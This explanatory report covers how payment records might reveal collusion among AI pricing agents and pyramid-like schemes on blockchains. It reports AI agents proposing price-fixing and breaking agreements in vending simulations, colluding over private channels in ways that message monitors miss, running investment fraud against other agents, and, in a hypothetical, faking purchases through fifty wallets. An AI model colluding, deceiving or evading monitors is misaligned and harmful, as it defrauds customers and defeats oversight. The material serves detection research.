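A payment graph is most likely to reveal collusion when the colluding firms compensate each other. Suppose Nimbus wins a $10 contract and pays Stratus $2 for quoting $12. The graph then has an edge from the buyer to Nimbus and, soon afterwards, one from Nimbus to Stratus. An analyst could search for competitors that pay each other after a sale, but would first have to know that the two firms compete, and the ledger doesn't record what they sell or the losing quote. The firms could also settle by bank transfer, which wouldn't appear on the ledger.

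Low customer overlap between sellers is even harder to interpret. The largest x402 sellers have few buyers in common, which could be because they agreed to divide the market, or because the market is young and most sellers offer unrelated services.

### One graph, three markets

The x402 payments to Nimbus and Stratus on an ordinary day look like this:

```
500 agents ── $0.005 each ──▶ Nimbus     ($2.50 in total)
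500 agents ── $0.005 each ──▶ Stratus    ($2.50 in total)
```

No edge joins the two sellers. At least three different markets would produce this graph, down to the last payment.

| | Cost per forecast | Why both charge $0.005 | What Nimbus would do if Stratus charged $0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | $0.002 | Each expects the other to answer a cut | Match it |
| Competition | Just under $0.005 | Neither can charge less without losing money | Keep its price |
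| Habit | $0.002 | Each firm's software always posts the same round number | Keep its price |

In the competitive market, both firms buy readings from a private network of weather stations and pay for them by bank transfer. If they paid on the same blockchain, an analyst might be able to estimate their costs and rule this market out. That would still leave collusion and habit, which have the same prices, costs and profits and differ only in how Nimbus would respond to a price cut that Stratus hasn't made.

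Habit is a realistic possibility when software sets the prices, and two firms that use the same AI model may have the same habits. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents based on twenty models bid in simulated auctions, with three differently instructed agents for each model. Xu and colleagues removed the part of each bid that could be explained by the features of the auctioned order. At a low randomness setting, the remaining parts had an average correlation of 0.053 between agents based on the same model, and almost exactly zero between agents based on different models. The effect is small and disappeared at higher settings. Xu and colleagues call bidders with correlated bids a conspiracy even if they have no agreement and don't know that their bids are linked. Under the definition used here, they are colluding only if someone would punish a bidder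 that broke the pattern.

### Where the claim of algorithmic collusion comes from

The modern debate began largely with an experiment that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. Two simulated firms repeatedly set prices in a market where customers shift gradually towards the cheaper one. Each firm uses a Q-learning program, which keeps a table that estimates the eventual profit from each price, given the prices both firms charged last time. The program fills in the table by trying prices and recording the results. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that such programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, and that Fish and colleagues later studied whether agents built on large language models would do the same.

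Researchers usually summarise such experiments with an index of profit:

index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means the firms earn the competitive profit, defined here as their profit at the Nash equilibrium, and 1 means they earn as much as a monopolist would. The Nash equilibrium is the pair of prices at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone.

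The index measures an outcome but can't show what sustains it. Fish and colleagues also looked for signs of punishment, partly by testing whether a firm's price rose and fell with its rival's previous price. But Tran and Yu found the same relationship in a language model that they had instructed to pursue only current profit. Such an agent has no reason to punish a rival, and lowers its price after a rival's cut because that is most profitable at the time.

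The evidence from real markets is also about outcomes. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) cites studies that link pricing software to higher margins at German petrol stations and, during economic recoveries, to higher rents in American apartment buildings.

### Forcing one seller to cheat

Tran and Yu's method, published in October 2026, measures the response directly. They let two AI agents compete in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used, and then proceed as follows:

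1. Save the state of the market, including both agents' histories and notes.
2. Make a copy. In the copy, replace one agent's next price with one that is 10% lower. Leave the original alone.
3. Let both versions continue with the same random numbers, so that any difference between them comes from the cut.
4. Compare the rival's next price in the two versions, and check whether the cut raised or lowered the cheater's profit.

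Suppose both firms charge $1.81 and the cheater cuts its price to $1.63. The rival's response is 1 if it then charges $1.63 in the copy and $1.81 in the original, matching the whole cut, and 0 if it charges $1.81 in both. A firm that only maximised its current profit would have a response of 0.29 to 0.44 in this market, depending on the prices and the size of the cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment.

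The method detected agents that were known to punish. Q-learning programs responded with 1.3 times the cheater's cut, which made the cheating unprofitable. A language model that Tran and Yu had told to punish responded with 1.72 times the cut.

They then trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned more. One group trained against a tit-for-tat rival, which copied the agent's last price. These agents learned that the rival would match any price cut, so they kept their prices high. Another group trained against a rival that cheated in about half the rounds by charging 10–25% less than the monopoly price. These agents learned to match the rival's cuts.

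Finally, Tran and Yu paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows one run of each kind.

| | Trained against tit-for-tat | Trained against a cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Price both copies settled on | About twice cost | About twice cost |
| Profit index | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Rival's response to a 10% cut | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Change in the cheater's profit, as a share of one round's competitive profit | +39% | −18% |

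Both pairs charged nearly the same price, about twice cost, in almost every round and earned nearly the same profit, so price records couldn't reveal that only the second pair enforced its prices. Each agent in the first pair avoided cutting its price because its tit-for-tat training rival would have responded, although its new rival would not. Neither agent had learned to respond to a price cut, because its training rival never cut first.

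Enforcement was also unreliable. Tran and Yu repeated the training against the cheater nine times with different random starts. In seven runs the copies kept their prices well above the competitive level, but a 10% cut lost money in only four of these, and only narrowly in two of the four. In the other two runs the copies undercut each other into a price war. With so few runs, the true rate of enforcement could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. Even where a 10% cut lost money, a cut of up to 5% could be profitable, because the pair had settled above the monopoly price and a small cut that the other copy matched brought both closer to it.

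Tran and Yu also tested language models without special training. Of nine kinds of pricing agent, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. OpenAI has since released several more capable models, and the study did not test other companies' leading models, so the result may not apply to agents in use today.

The same distinction matters for trading. In December 2025, Rogelberg's *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* reported on simulations by researchers at the Wharton School and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Traders with private information can profit jointly by trading less aggressively, because large orders move the price against them. In Tran and Yu's version of such a market, Q-learning programs held back almost as much as a cartel would. But when one program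 was made to trade more aggressively, it earned more and its rival didn't react. Random price movements early in training had made aggressive orders look bad, so the programs had stopped trying them. Other traders are worse off in such a market, but the programs aren't held back by a threat of retaliation that a regulator could remove.

### Real price cuts as tests

Tran and Yu suggest testing an agent in a replica of its market, or comparing its responses across similar markets. A full replica of a public blockchain market isn't possible, because nobody can copy the private software of everyone who trades on it. An analyst might be able to use price cuts that sellers make on their own instead.

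Suppose Stratus really does cut its price to $0.004 on Monday, and on Tuesday Nimbus's customers also start paying $0.004. The ledger records the time and amount of each payment, so the analyst can calculate a response of 1. The ledger also shows how many of Nimbus's customers moved to Stratus on Monday, which helps the analyst estimate how strongly an honest competitor would respond. With thousands of sellers, the analyst might have many such episodes to compare.

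Even so, a response of 1 may not indicate collusion. When forecasts are identical and buyers always choose the cheaper one, an honest competitor has to match a cut or lose all its customers. The benchmark of 0.29 to 0.44 applies only to a market where buyers switch gradually. The weather-station network may also have lowered its fees on Monday, in which case Nimbus was responding to lower costs. In Tran and Yu's experiment, the original market shows what the rival would have charged without the cut, but the ledger provides no such comparison. The ledger doesn't reliably record prices either, because a payment of $0.004 might be for a shorter forecast.

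Successful collusion also produces few cuts to study. If Stratus believes the threat, it never cheats and Nimbus never has to respond. Cuts therefore come disproportionately from markets where the threat is weak or absent.

Prices after the cut may be more informative. Eschenbaum and Meylahn analysed a game in which two firms each choose a low, middle or high price, which gives nine possible pairs of prices. They drew a graph with these pairs as nodes and an edge from each pair to the one that would follow it. In a competitive example, every pair leads straight to both firms charging the low price. In a collusive example, a cut from the high price leads first to both firms charging the low price, as punishment, and then back to both charging the high price. Seven of the nine pairs pass through that punishment stage.

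They found similar bottlenecks in the strategies of 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs. Three measures of the graph's structure, including how many situations lead through a single node, correlated with the profit index at 0.57 to 0.67 in absolute value. The method doesn't require data on costs or demand, but the auditor must be able to query each program for the price it would charge in every situation. A payment record contains only the situations that occurred. If Nimbus and Stratus both cut their prices to $0.004 for two days and then returned together to $0.005, the record would fit either a punishment followed by a truce or a weekend promotion.

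The method can also miss the harshest punishment, in which a single price cut leads to low prices forever. It treats 28 equilibria in the three-price game as competitive, but 27 of them contain a threat of this kind.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that a marketplace watch for matching price rises and automatically suspend the sellers involved. That would stop some cartels, but it would also suspend honest sellers whenever a shared supplier raised its fees. The paper also recommends monitoring the agents' written reasoning for signs of collusion, which requires evidence that isn't on the ledger.

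### What agents write and what they do

Messages seem like the natural evidence of an explicit agreement, and AI agents sometimes write incriminating ones. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that in an Andon Labs simulation of agents managing competing vending machines, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

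In a later simulation, the agents made agreements and then broke them. Vending Times (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and finished with the highest average balance. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 had identified price-fixing as a possible violation of American competition law but later moved towards similar coordination. Proposing a cartel may be illegal even if the cartel fails. But an analyst with only the payment data would see prices fall as the agreements collapsed, and might conclude that competition was working well.

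Agents can also make threats they don't carry out. In Tran and Yu's tests, open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses and did retaliate.

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined agents' messages and actions together. The agents worked as a team, not as competitors, on tasks such as transferring patients between hospitals, assigning software jobs and scheduling meetings. The researchers gave two members of a team a private channel and measured whether the pair began to favour itself at the others' expense.

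The measure for actions is based on each agent's regret, which is how much better it could have done by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's own. For messages, another AI model rated how collusive the conversation was from 0 to 5. The table shows how many of the 19 models tested scored higher than in teams without a private channel.

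| | Pair received only the private channel | Pair was also told to maximise its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Message rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a private channel, and that they often do so without saying anything suspicious. The first column supports this only weakly, because chance alone would raise the advantage for about half the models even if the channel had no effect, and it rose for 11 of 19. The second column is more convincing, but those agents had instructions to favour themselves.

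More usefully, the study found that the two kinds of evidence often conflict. Some pairs gained an advantage without sending suspicious messages, while others planned to collude and then chose harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Across models, higher message ratings didn't go with larger advantages. So a monitor that read only messages would miss some cases and raise false alarms in others. A payment analyst would have even less information. Calculating regret requires knowing the team's goal and every option each agent had, and Nakamura and colleagues also knew in advance which two agents to examine.

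A private channel made a much larger difference in an experiment on fraud. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social media platform with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all AI agents. The fraudsters posted scams such as fake investments, won users' trust in private messages and then asked for money. They were told to deceive as many users as possible, but they could decide whether to work together.

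When the DeepSeek-R1 model played the fraudsters, 41% of users lost money if the fraudsters could confer privately, compared with 17% if they couldn't. The share of private conversations that ended in fraud rose from 35.0% to 60.2%. Fraudsters commented on one another's posts to make them more visible, and 41% of potential victims had private conversations with at least two fraudsters.

These figures depend heavily on the victims' model, which was fairly small. In a separate test where the fraudsters ran on DeepSeek-V3, 11% of users on the small model lost money, compared with 1% of users on DeepSeek-V3.

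The fraudsters are closer to a dishonest team under one principal than to a cartel, since they share a goal and nobody has to threaten anyone. If their victims paid on a blockchain, the transaction graph would have an edge from each victim to whichever fraudster collected the money. The accomplices who praised the investment in the comments would have no edge unless they received a share.

Ren and colleagues caught most of the fraudsters without using payment data. An AI model read each agent's public posts and comments and banned the agents it considered risky. Against fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3, its precision was 100% and its recall 74.5%, and the share of users who lost money fell from 15% to 3%. Its task was easier than that of most real monitors, because one account in eleven was a fraudster.

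### Collusion on blockchains so far

Nobody appears to have documented a case of AI agents colluding on a public blockchain. Tacit collusion needn't leave a trace on the chain, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that collusion is rare.

The closest precedent involves simple trading bots on Ethereum. *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019) studied how these bots competed to exploit price differences between exchanges. Only the first transaction to reach an exchange could take the profit, so the bots bid against each other by offering higher network fees. Each increase left the winner less profit, so all the bots would have gained from bidding less aggressively.

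Over time, most of the bots came to raise their bids by either 15% or about 12.5%, the smallest increase that the most common Ethereum software would pass on. The study proved that two bots could sustain cooperation by taking turns making the smallest raise, with either one responding to cheating by bidding away the entire profit. It found that the bots were moving towards such cooperation, but not that they had reached it. The small raises are ambiguous evidence of cooperation, because a bot trying only to outbid its rival as cheaply as possible would also raise by the minimum.

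The researchers could study the bidding only because they had set up six computers to record bids spreading through the network. In one auction, two bots made 85 bids in less than 14 seconds, and the ledger kept one from each. Many other opportunities attracted only one bidder. The other bots may have missed them, or they may have agreed elsewhere to stay away, and the ledger would be the same either way.

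Ethereum's later auctions leave a better record. Specialist firms called builders assemble blocks and bid to have theirs added to the chain, and services called relays pass on these bids and publish them. *To Compete or To Collude*, by Wu, Thiery and colleagues, finds in a game-theoretic model that builders in a decentralised market would have an incentive to collude, but it doesn't show that any builder has done so.

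Xu and colleagues looked for suspicious patterns in 77,684 of these bids, which 39 builder identities made over 24 days. In five pairs of identities, the bids moved almost in step, with correlations of up to 0.992 after adjusting for public information, and the two identities rarely overtook each other for the highest bid. Colluding builders might behave this way, but in each pair both identities belonged to the same operator, which is lawful and common. Xu and colleagues know of no behavioural statistic that can distinguish collusion from a shared operator, and collecting more bids didn't help.

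They recommend counting independent bidders instead of trying to detect conspiracies. On one day, 40 identities took part in the auctions. Market concentration was measured by summing the squared shares of leading bids. Treating each identity as a separate firm gave an index of 0.066, equivalent to about 15 equal firms. Grouping the identities by known ownership links left 23 operators and raised the index to 0.228, equivalent to between four and five equal firms.

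Transaction graphs can help count independent sellers, because shared funding helps identify addresses with a common owner. The number of independent sellers affects how easily they collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two pricing agents took an average of 195 rounds to reach sustained high prices, and four took 542. With five agents, none of the ten runs reached sustained high prices within 1,000 rounds. A market with five seller addresses but only two owners would therefore deserve closer attention than one with five separate owners.

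## Pyramid-like schemes: payouts funded by later entrants

A pyramid-like scheme pays its early members with money from later ones. A complete payment record should therefore reveal more about these schemes than about collusion between rival sellers, who can collude without paying each other. Researchers have been building detectors for pyramid-like schemes on Ethereum for years.

### Ponzi schemes, pyramid schemes and ordinary business

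The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Ponzi Scheme* defines a Ponzi scheme as a fraud that "pays existing investors with funds collected from new investors". The organisers usually promise to invest the money, but often don't. The scheme has little or no real income, so it needs a constant supply of new money and tends to collapse when recruits run short or many investors cash out.

In a pyramid scheme, participants try to make money solely by recruiting others, according to the SEC's *Pyramid Schemes*. A Ponzi investor is promised returns without having to recruit anyone. Some frauds combine the two. The SEC's *Beware of Pyramid Schemes Posing as Multi-Level Marketing Programs* describes Rex Venture Group, a $600 million fraud with about a million customers, which offered both a daily "profit share" and bonuses for recruiting. Both Ponzi and pyramid schemes count as pyramid-like here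 because later entrants fund the payouts to earlier ones.

Honest businesses also pay people for finding customers and pass money along chains of firms. Pyramid-like schemes differ because they fund payouts with money from later entrants, so the payouts would eventually stop if nobody new joined.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the money | What that person gets | If nobody new joins |
|---|---|---|---|
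| Ponzi scheme | Later investors | A promised return | Payouts stop |
| Pyramid scheme | Later recruits | A chance to earn by recruiting | Payouts stop |
| Referral fee | A customer | A product | Referral fees stop, but existing customers keep buying |
| Resale | The final customer | A product | The resellers keep selling |
| Subcontracting | A client | Finished work | The same firms keep working |

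It can be hard to tell whether a multi-level marketing company is a pyramid scheme. These companies sell through a network of participants, who can earn from their own sales and from those of the people they recruit. The most widely cited American test comes from a 1975 decision by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. Under that test, participants in a pyramid scheme pay for the right to sell a product and the right to earn recruiting rewards "unrelated to the sale of the product to ultimate users". The FTC's *Business Guidance Concerning Multi-Level Marketing* adds that a company can sell good products to real customers and still be a pyramid scheme.

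### The same tree with the money reversed

Suppose a scheme charges each entrant $100, which goes to their recruiter. The founder joins free and recruits three members, each of whom recruits three more, and so on until the scheme has five levels and 121 members.

| Level | Members | Each pays | Each receives | Each gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the founder) | 1 | $0 | $300 | +$300 |
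| 2 | 3 | $100 | $300 | +$200 |
| 3 | 9 | $100 | $300 | +$200 |
| 4 | 27 | $100 | $300 | +$200 |
| 5 | 81 | $100 | $0 | −$100 |

The 81 members in the last level recover nothing. Their combined loss of $8,100 is exactly what the other 40 members gained.

If those 81 each recruited three people, they would come out ahead, and the 243 newcomers would lose their money instead. About 67% of members would still lose. If each member recruits *m* others, the share in the last level approaches (*m* − 1)/*m* as the scheme grows. In the SEC's example, each participant recruits six, so about 83% would be in the last level. The eleventh level of recruits would need more people than live in the United States.

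Now suppose a client pays an AI agent $12,100 to translate an archive. The agent translates one part, keeps $100 for that part and hires three other agents to translate the rest. Each of them does the same, down to the fifth level.

| Level | Agents | Each receives | Each pays to sub-agents | Each keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $12,100 | $12,000 | $100 |
| 2 | 3 | $4,000 | $3,900 | $100 |
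| 3 | 9 | $1,300 | $1,200 | $100 |
| 4 | 27 | $400 | $300 | $100 |
| 5 | 81 | $100 | $0 | $100 |

Both graphs contain the same tree of 121 nodes. In the pyramid, money flows from the newest members towards the founder, whereas in the translation job it starts with a client outside the tree and flows from the first agent towards the newest hires.

The direction of payments alone can't identify a pyramid scheme, because money also flows towards the top in ordinary resale. If 81 customers buy from 27 shops, which buy from nine wholesalers, the customers get no money back either, but they have the goods they wanted.

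An analyst can instead calculate how much of the participants' earnings came from outside. Let *G* be the total gain of all the participants who came out ahead, and *L* the total loss of those who came out behind. Payments between participants cancel out, so the difference *G* − *L* must be the net amount *R* that came from outsiders. The share of the earnings that outsiders covered is then

outside share = *R* / *G* = 1 − *L* / *G*

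For the pyramid, this is 1 − 8,100/8,100, or 0%. For the translation job, it is 100%, because nobody lost anything. Using net gains avoids counting the same money again each time it passes down the tree. The 121 agents received $54,700 in total, although the client paid only $12,100.

A low outside share isn't proof of a pyramid. A new company that pays its staff with investors' money also has a low share until it finds customers.

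### Who counts as an outside buyer

The result also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary between members and outside buyers. Suppose the 81 people in the pyramid's last level were ordinary customers who wanted a $100 product and never intended to recruit anyone. They would then be outside buyers, and their $8,100 would cover everything the remaining 40 members gained. The outside share would rise from 0% to 100% even though the payments were the same.

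American courts have faced the same problem. The FTC accused Neora, a direct seller from Texas, of running a pyramid scheme, and lost on 28 September 2023, according to Social Selling News' *Neora Triumphs over FTC in Landmark Case* (2023). Citeline's *Direct Seller’s Data Counters FTC’s Pyramid Scheme Complaint* reports that the judge wrote that the question depended on whether sales to the company's own representatives were sales to ultimate users, and that the FTC had simply assumed they weren't. Neora's representatives may have bought its products to use them, to resell them or to qualify for rewards, and a list of payments looks the same in all three cases.

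The FTC guidance also rejects any test based on percentages. A company that earns most of its revenue from outside customers may still be a pyramid scheme if its pay plan mainly encourages recruiting. A low share of revenue from outside customers is therefore a reason to investigate, but a high share doesn't rule out a pyramid scheme.

One FTC case suggests a way to infer buyers' motives from sales data. BurnLounge sold packages of music merchandise and sales websites, and argued that its participants wanted the merchandise. When a court ordered the company to sell the packages separately from the earning opportunity, monthly sales fell by almost 98%. An analyst could look for similar drops in a blockchain record. If sales collapse when a seller stops paying recruiting rewards, most of its buyers were probably paying for the rewards. But this method works only if the seller changes its rules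 and nothing else drives buyers away at the same time.

FTC staff have also seen participants make purchases in the names of fake customers to satisfy sales requirements. This is easier on a blockchain, where a new address is free. If the founder of the $100 pyramid creates 81 extra addresses and uses them to buy $8,100 worth of reports from the founder's own address, an analyst who mistakes these addresses for outsiders will calculate *R* as $8,100 and *G* as $16,200, double its previous value, giving an outside share of 50%. The founder's only expense is network fees. Tracing where the addresses got their first funds might expose this, with the difficulties already described.

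### Detecting Ponzi contracts on Ethereum

Most detectors for blockchains look for Ponzi contracts, which are smart contracts that pay earlier depositors with later deposits. The payout rule is part of the program, so anyone can inspect it. *Data-driven Smart Ponzi Scheme Detection* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes four common designs.

| Design | Who receives a new deposit |
|---|---|
| Array | Earlier investors in order of arrival, when the contract has enough money to pay them |
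| Tree | The new investor's recruiter and the people above that recruiter |
| Handover | The previous investor, who gets back the original investment plus fixed interest |
| Waterfall | Existing investors in turn, each of whom gets a fixed percentage of their own investment until the deposit runs out |

Suppose an array contract promises five times the deposit, and everyone deposits 1 ether. It can pay the first investor after five deposits and the second after ten. After 100 deposits it has paid 20 people, and the other 80 have received nothing.

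Some early detectors used features of each contract's payments. Liang, Wu and colleagues give two from previous research: the share of payees who had invested before being paid, and the share of investors who had been paid at least once. If a contract had run the $100 pyramid, 39 of its 40 payees (97.5%) would have invested first, but only 39 of its 120 investors (32.5%) would have been paid. An honest lottery would produce similar figures, because it pays only people who bought tickets and most of them win nothing.

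Yu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Ponzi Scheme Detection in Ethereum Transaction Network*, also used the graph of transactions around each contract. They described each contract by 14 features, such as how many payments it received and made, their average and largest amounts, and how long it was active. They connected the contracts to everyone who had traded with them and trained a graph neural network to recognise the Ponzi contracts. On three samples, each with 250 Ponzi contracts and 250 others, the network's precision was 86–88% and its recall 92–94%. A classifier that used the 14 features without the graph had a recall of 74–78%, so the graph helped find more of the Ponzi contracts.

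A detector of this kind can only work after people have paid in. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Dual-channel Early Warning Framework for Ethereum Ponzi Schemes*, collected 298 known Ponzi contracts and found that 68 had no transactions and only 75 had at least 100. Their detector, Ponzi-Warning, combines features of a contract's code with its payments so far. They tested it in steps, from the first ten payments to the first hundred.

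PonziGuard, from Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Detection of Ponzi schemes on Ethereum*, needs no real payments. It runs the contract privately and watches what happens to the money:

1. It reads the contract's code to find functions that accept money, and works out which functions depend on one another.
2. It generates test transactions that imitate a series of investors paying in growing amounts.
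3. While the contract runs, it marks data such as each payer's address and the amount, and follows the marked data through the program.
4. It draws a graph whose nodes are the program's operations and whose edges represent the order of the operations and the movement of the marked data.
5. A graph neural network classifies this graph as Ponzi or not.

This graph represents the inside of a program, not a set of payments. In a typical Ponzi contract, one part stores each investor's address and deposit. Another part checks whether the contract's balance covers the next promised payout and, if so, pays the stored address. A gambling contract also takes money from many people and pays some of them, but only those who guessed correctly. PonziGuard's definition excludes gambling because a Ponzi contract promises everyone a profit as long as new investors keep arriving.

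Running the code also avoids some false alarms. The contract squareRootPonzi never pays anyone because a programming error makes it fail every time. An earlier study classified it as a Ponzi scheme because its code appears to follow the usual logic.

On a dataset of 6,498 contracts, 314 of them Ponzi schemes, PonziGuard had a precision of 96.9% and a recall of 98.2%. A payment-based method by Yu and others, apparently the 2021 network, had a precision of only 69.6% and a recall of 63.4% on the same contracts. Its scores may have dropped from the original results partly because Ponzi schemes made up half of its original samples but less than 5% of this dataset.

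Liang and colleagues then replayed Ethereum's entire history up to January 2022, and PonziGuard identified 805 Ponzi contracts. The researchers checked 50 of them by hand and agreed with all 50. This is evidence of the detector's precision but not its recall, because nobody knows how many Ponzi contracts it missed. The researchers estimate the economic loss at 281,700 ether, or about $500 million, but that is the total investors paid in. Ponzi contracts return some of it to earlier investors, so investors' combined loss must have been smaller.

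They also tested about 10,000 contracts from March 2024 and confirmed 15 Ponzi schemes. Most of the 15 had no transactions except their own creation, so their payment graphs would have contained nothing to analyse. Even if all 10,000 contracts had been active, Ponzi schemes were so rare that most of the 2021 network's alerts would have been false. Its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 14% of ordinary contracts. At that rate it would flag about 1,400 of the 10,000, and only about 14 of those would be Ponzi schemes, a precision of 1%.

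### Forsage

Forsage is one of the largest alleged pyramid schemes to have run on public blockchains. The SEC (2022) charged 11 people over it, including its four founders, and said Forsage had raised more than $300 million from millions of investors through contracts on Ethereum, Tron and Binance's blockchain. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023) charged the founders with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and put the total at about $340 million.

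According to the indictment, an investor bought a "slot" by sending cryptocurrency to a Forsage contract, which immediately passed the money to earlier investors. Investors could earn more by buying more slots and by recruiting others. The account at the top, number 1, had paid nothing to join and became the recruiter of anyone who signed up without a referral link. Its income went to another contract, which divided it among four wallets that sent money to the founders' personal wallets.

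The public record showed where the money went. In the Ethereum program, which took about 70% of all investments, more than 80% of investors got back less ether than they had paid in, and more than half received nothing. The founders had told investors that all the money went to members, but prosecutors say part of the code diverted some of it to accounts the founders controlled. In April 2021, two founders said in an interview that Forsage had made 50 people millionaires, but blockchain analysis found that only account number 1 had received more than a million dollars in either the Ethereum or the Tron program.

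One of Forsage's founders denied that it was a pyramid scheme, arguing that its administrators didn't hold the money. The accounting test doesn't depend on who holds the money between payments, and a contract that sends each deposit straight to earlier investors still has no outside revenue.

All this information was public while Forsage was still recruiting. The Philippine securities regulator issued a warning in June 2020, about five months after the launch, and Montana ordered Forsage to stop operating there in March 2021. The founders answered the accusations in videos and kept promoting the scheme. The transparent ledger made it possible to analyse Forsage, but people still joined.

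The criminal charges are still unproven. The Block's *Alleged Forsage co-founder extradited from Thailand, pleads not guilty* (2026) reported that Olena Oblamska, one of the alleged founders, pleaded not guilty after her extradition from Thailand in May 2026, and that the other three remained at large. In June, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Vladimir Okhotnikov et al* listed her trial for 10 November.

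### What changes when the members are AI agents

Investigators could read Forsage's payout rule because its founders had put it in a public contract. A scheme among AI agents could keep the rule in private software. For example, a server could sell "partner access" for $100 through x402 and promise partners $100 for each new partner they bring. Each fee would arrive at the operator's address as a normal settlement. The operator's program would then apply the rule and send each payout as an ordinary USDC transfer. The USDC contract doesn't contain the rule, so PonziGuard would have no payout rule to test.

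The analyst would have to infer the rule from the payments. If an earlier partner receives $100 within minutes of every new entry, the rule is fairly easy to guess. The operator could hide it by paying once a week or combining several rewards. If the analyst's graph contains only x402 settlements, it leaves out the payouts, and the scheme looks like any other seller with many customers.

The analyst also can't test the scheme in advance if the payout rule runs in private software. Anyone can simulate what a public contract will do when new deposits stop, but when the rule is private, the analyst may have to wait until recruits run out, and by then the last members have already lost their money. The operator can also change a private rule at any time.

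Outside revenue may also be missing from the ledger, for example when a gateway's customers pay by card. An operator who was paying early members with later members' fees could claim to have such customers, and no one could disprove this from the ledger.

Some member addresses may belong to the operator. Suppose that the founder of the $100 pyramid owns all 13 addresses in the first three levels. The founder then paid the 12 entry fees within that group to their own addresses and made the group's entire profit of $2,700. The ledger appears to show 13 successful members, which makes the scheme attractive to newcomers. Grouping the addresses correctly would make the scheme easier to recognise. If the founder owned all 121 addresses, nobody would have lost anything, and the apparent pyramid would be self-dealing designed to look like growth.

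The ultimate user is also harder to identify. An agent that buys market data, turns it into a report and sells the report is both a customer and a seller. The FTC considers whether participants buy to meet real demand, either their own or their customers'. An agent's purchase meets real demand if its principal or a later customer needs the data, but the payment record doesn't include that information.

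Nobody appears to have documented a pyramid or Ponzi scheme run by AI agents on a public blockchain. The closest evidence is the simulated social network described earlier, in which AI fraudsters promoted fake investments to other agents. The closed clusters on x402 differ from a pyramid because they recycle one funder's money, while a pyramid needs new money from people who will lose it.

No cases are known, but the main studies of x402 may have missed some because they looked for self-dealing and inflated volume, not for payouts funded by later entrants. The typical payment in this market is about a cent, so a scheme that charged its members one cent at a time would not stand out the way one with a $100 entry fee would.

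## Intent, false alarms and adaptation

Suppose an analyst shows that a seller pays its early partners out of later partners' entry fees. To convict the operator of fraud, a prosecutor would also have to prove what the operator knew and intended. A payment record contains at most indirect evidence of either.

### What the law requires someone to know

A crime generally requires a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, according to the legal website Just Security.

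The main American law against laundering is section 1956 of the federal criminal code. It applies to anyone who makes a financial transaction "knowing that the property involved" represents the proceeds of some unlawful activity, according to govinfo's *Laundering of monetary instruments*. The Justice Department's *Jury Instruction* says the person needn't know which crime produced the money, only that it came from some felony. Under the *Money Laundering Control Act of 1986*, the money must actually be the proceeds of a crime on the statute's list. The person must also, for example, intend to promote such a crime or know that the transaction is meant to hide where the money came from. *Money Laundering Offenses*, drafted by a committee of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, has separate jury instructions for promotion and concealment.

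The mule M1 received $2,900 from S and sent $2,800 to T. M1 may be guilty of this offence if M1 knew that the money came from a felony and that the transfer would help to hide its source. The two payments would be the same if M1 had believed that S was an employer and T a supplier, but M1 would then have lacked the knowledge the offence requires.

Fraud requires deception. The federal wire fraud statute, which Forsage's founders allegedly conspired to violate, covers schemes to defraud people or to get their money through false promises. A seller that buys from itself to test its software deceives nobody, but the same purchases could be part of a fraud if the seller showed them to investors as proof of demand.

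### Whose state of mind counts

An AI agent can make payments that neither its principal nor its developer specifically chose. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that, in most jurisdictions, only a legal person, such as a human or a company, can be sued or have legally relevant intent. AI agents aren't legal persons, so someone else must be liable for what they do. The candidates include the programmer, the model's developer, the user and any regulated firm involved.

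Suppose that Dana, the florist, also sells a feed of flower prices through x402 and tells an agent to improve its ranking. The agent opens fifty wallets and uses them to buy the feed from Dana. A stranger sees the ranking and pays for a year's access. Dana's state of mind could be any of the following:

- Dana asked for fake purchases. Dana intended the deception and used the agent as a tool.
- Dana noticed the purchases, understood them and let them continue. For some offences, knowledge or recklessness could be enough.
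- Dana never looked. Dana may have had no guilty state of mind, and neither may the developer, who sold a general-purpose agent.

In the third case, there may be a victim but nobody who intended the harm. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that if liability depends on intention, people might escape it by using AI programs, which don't have intentions in the way humans do.

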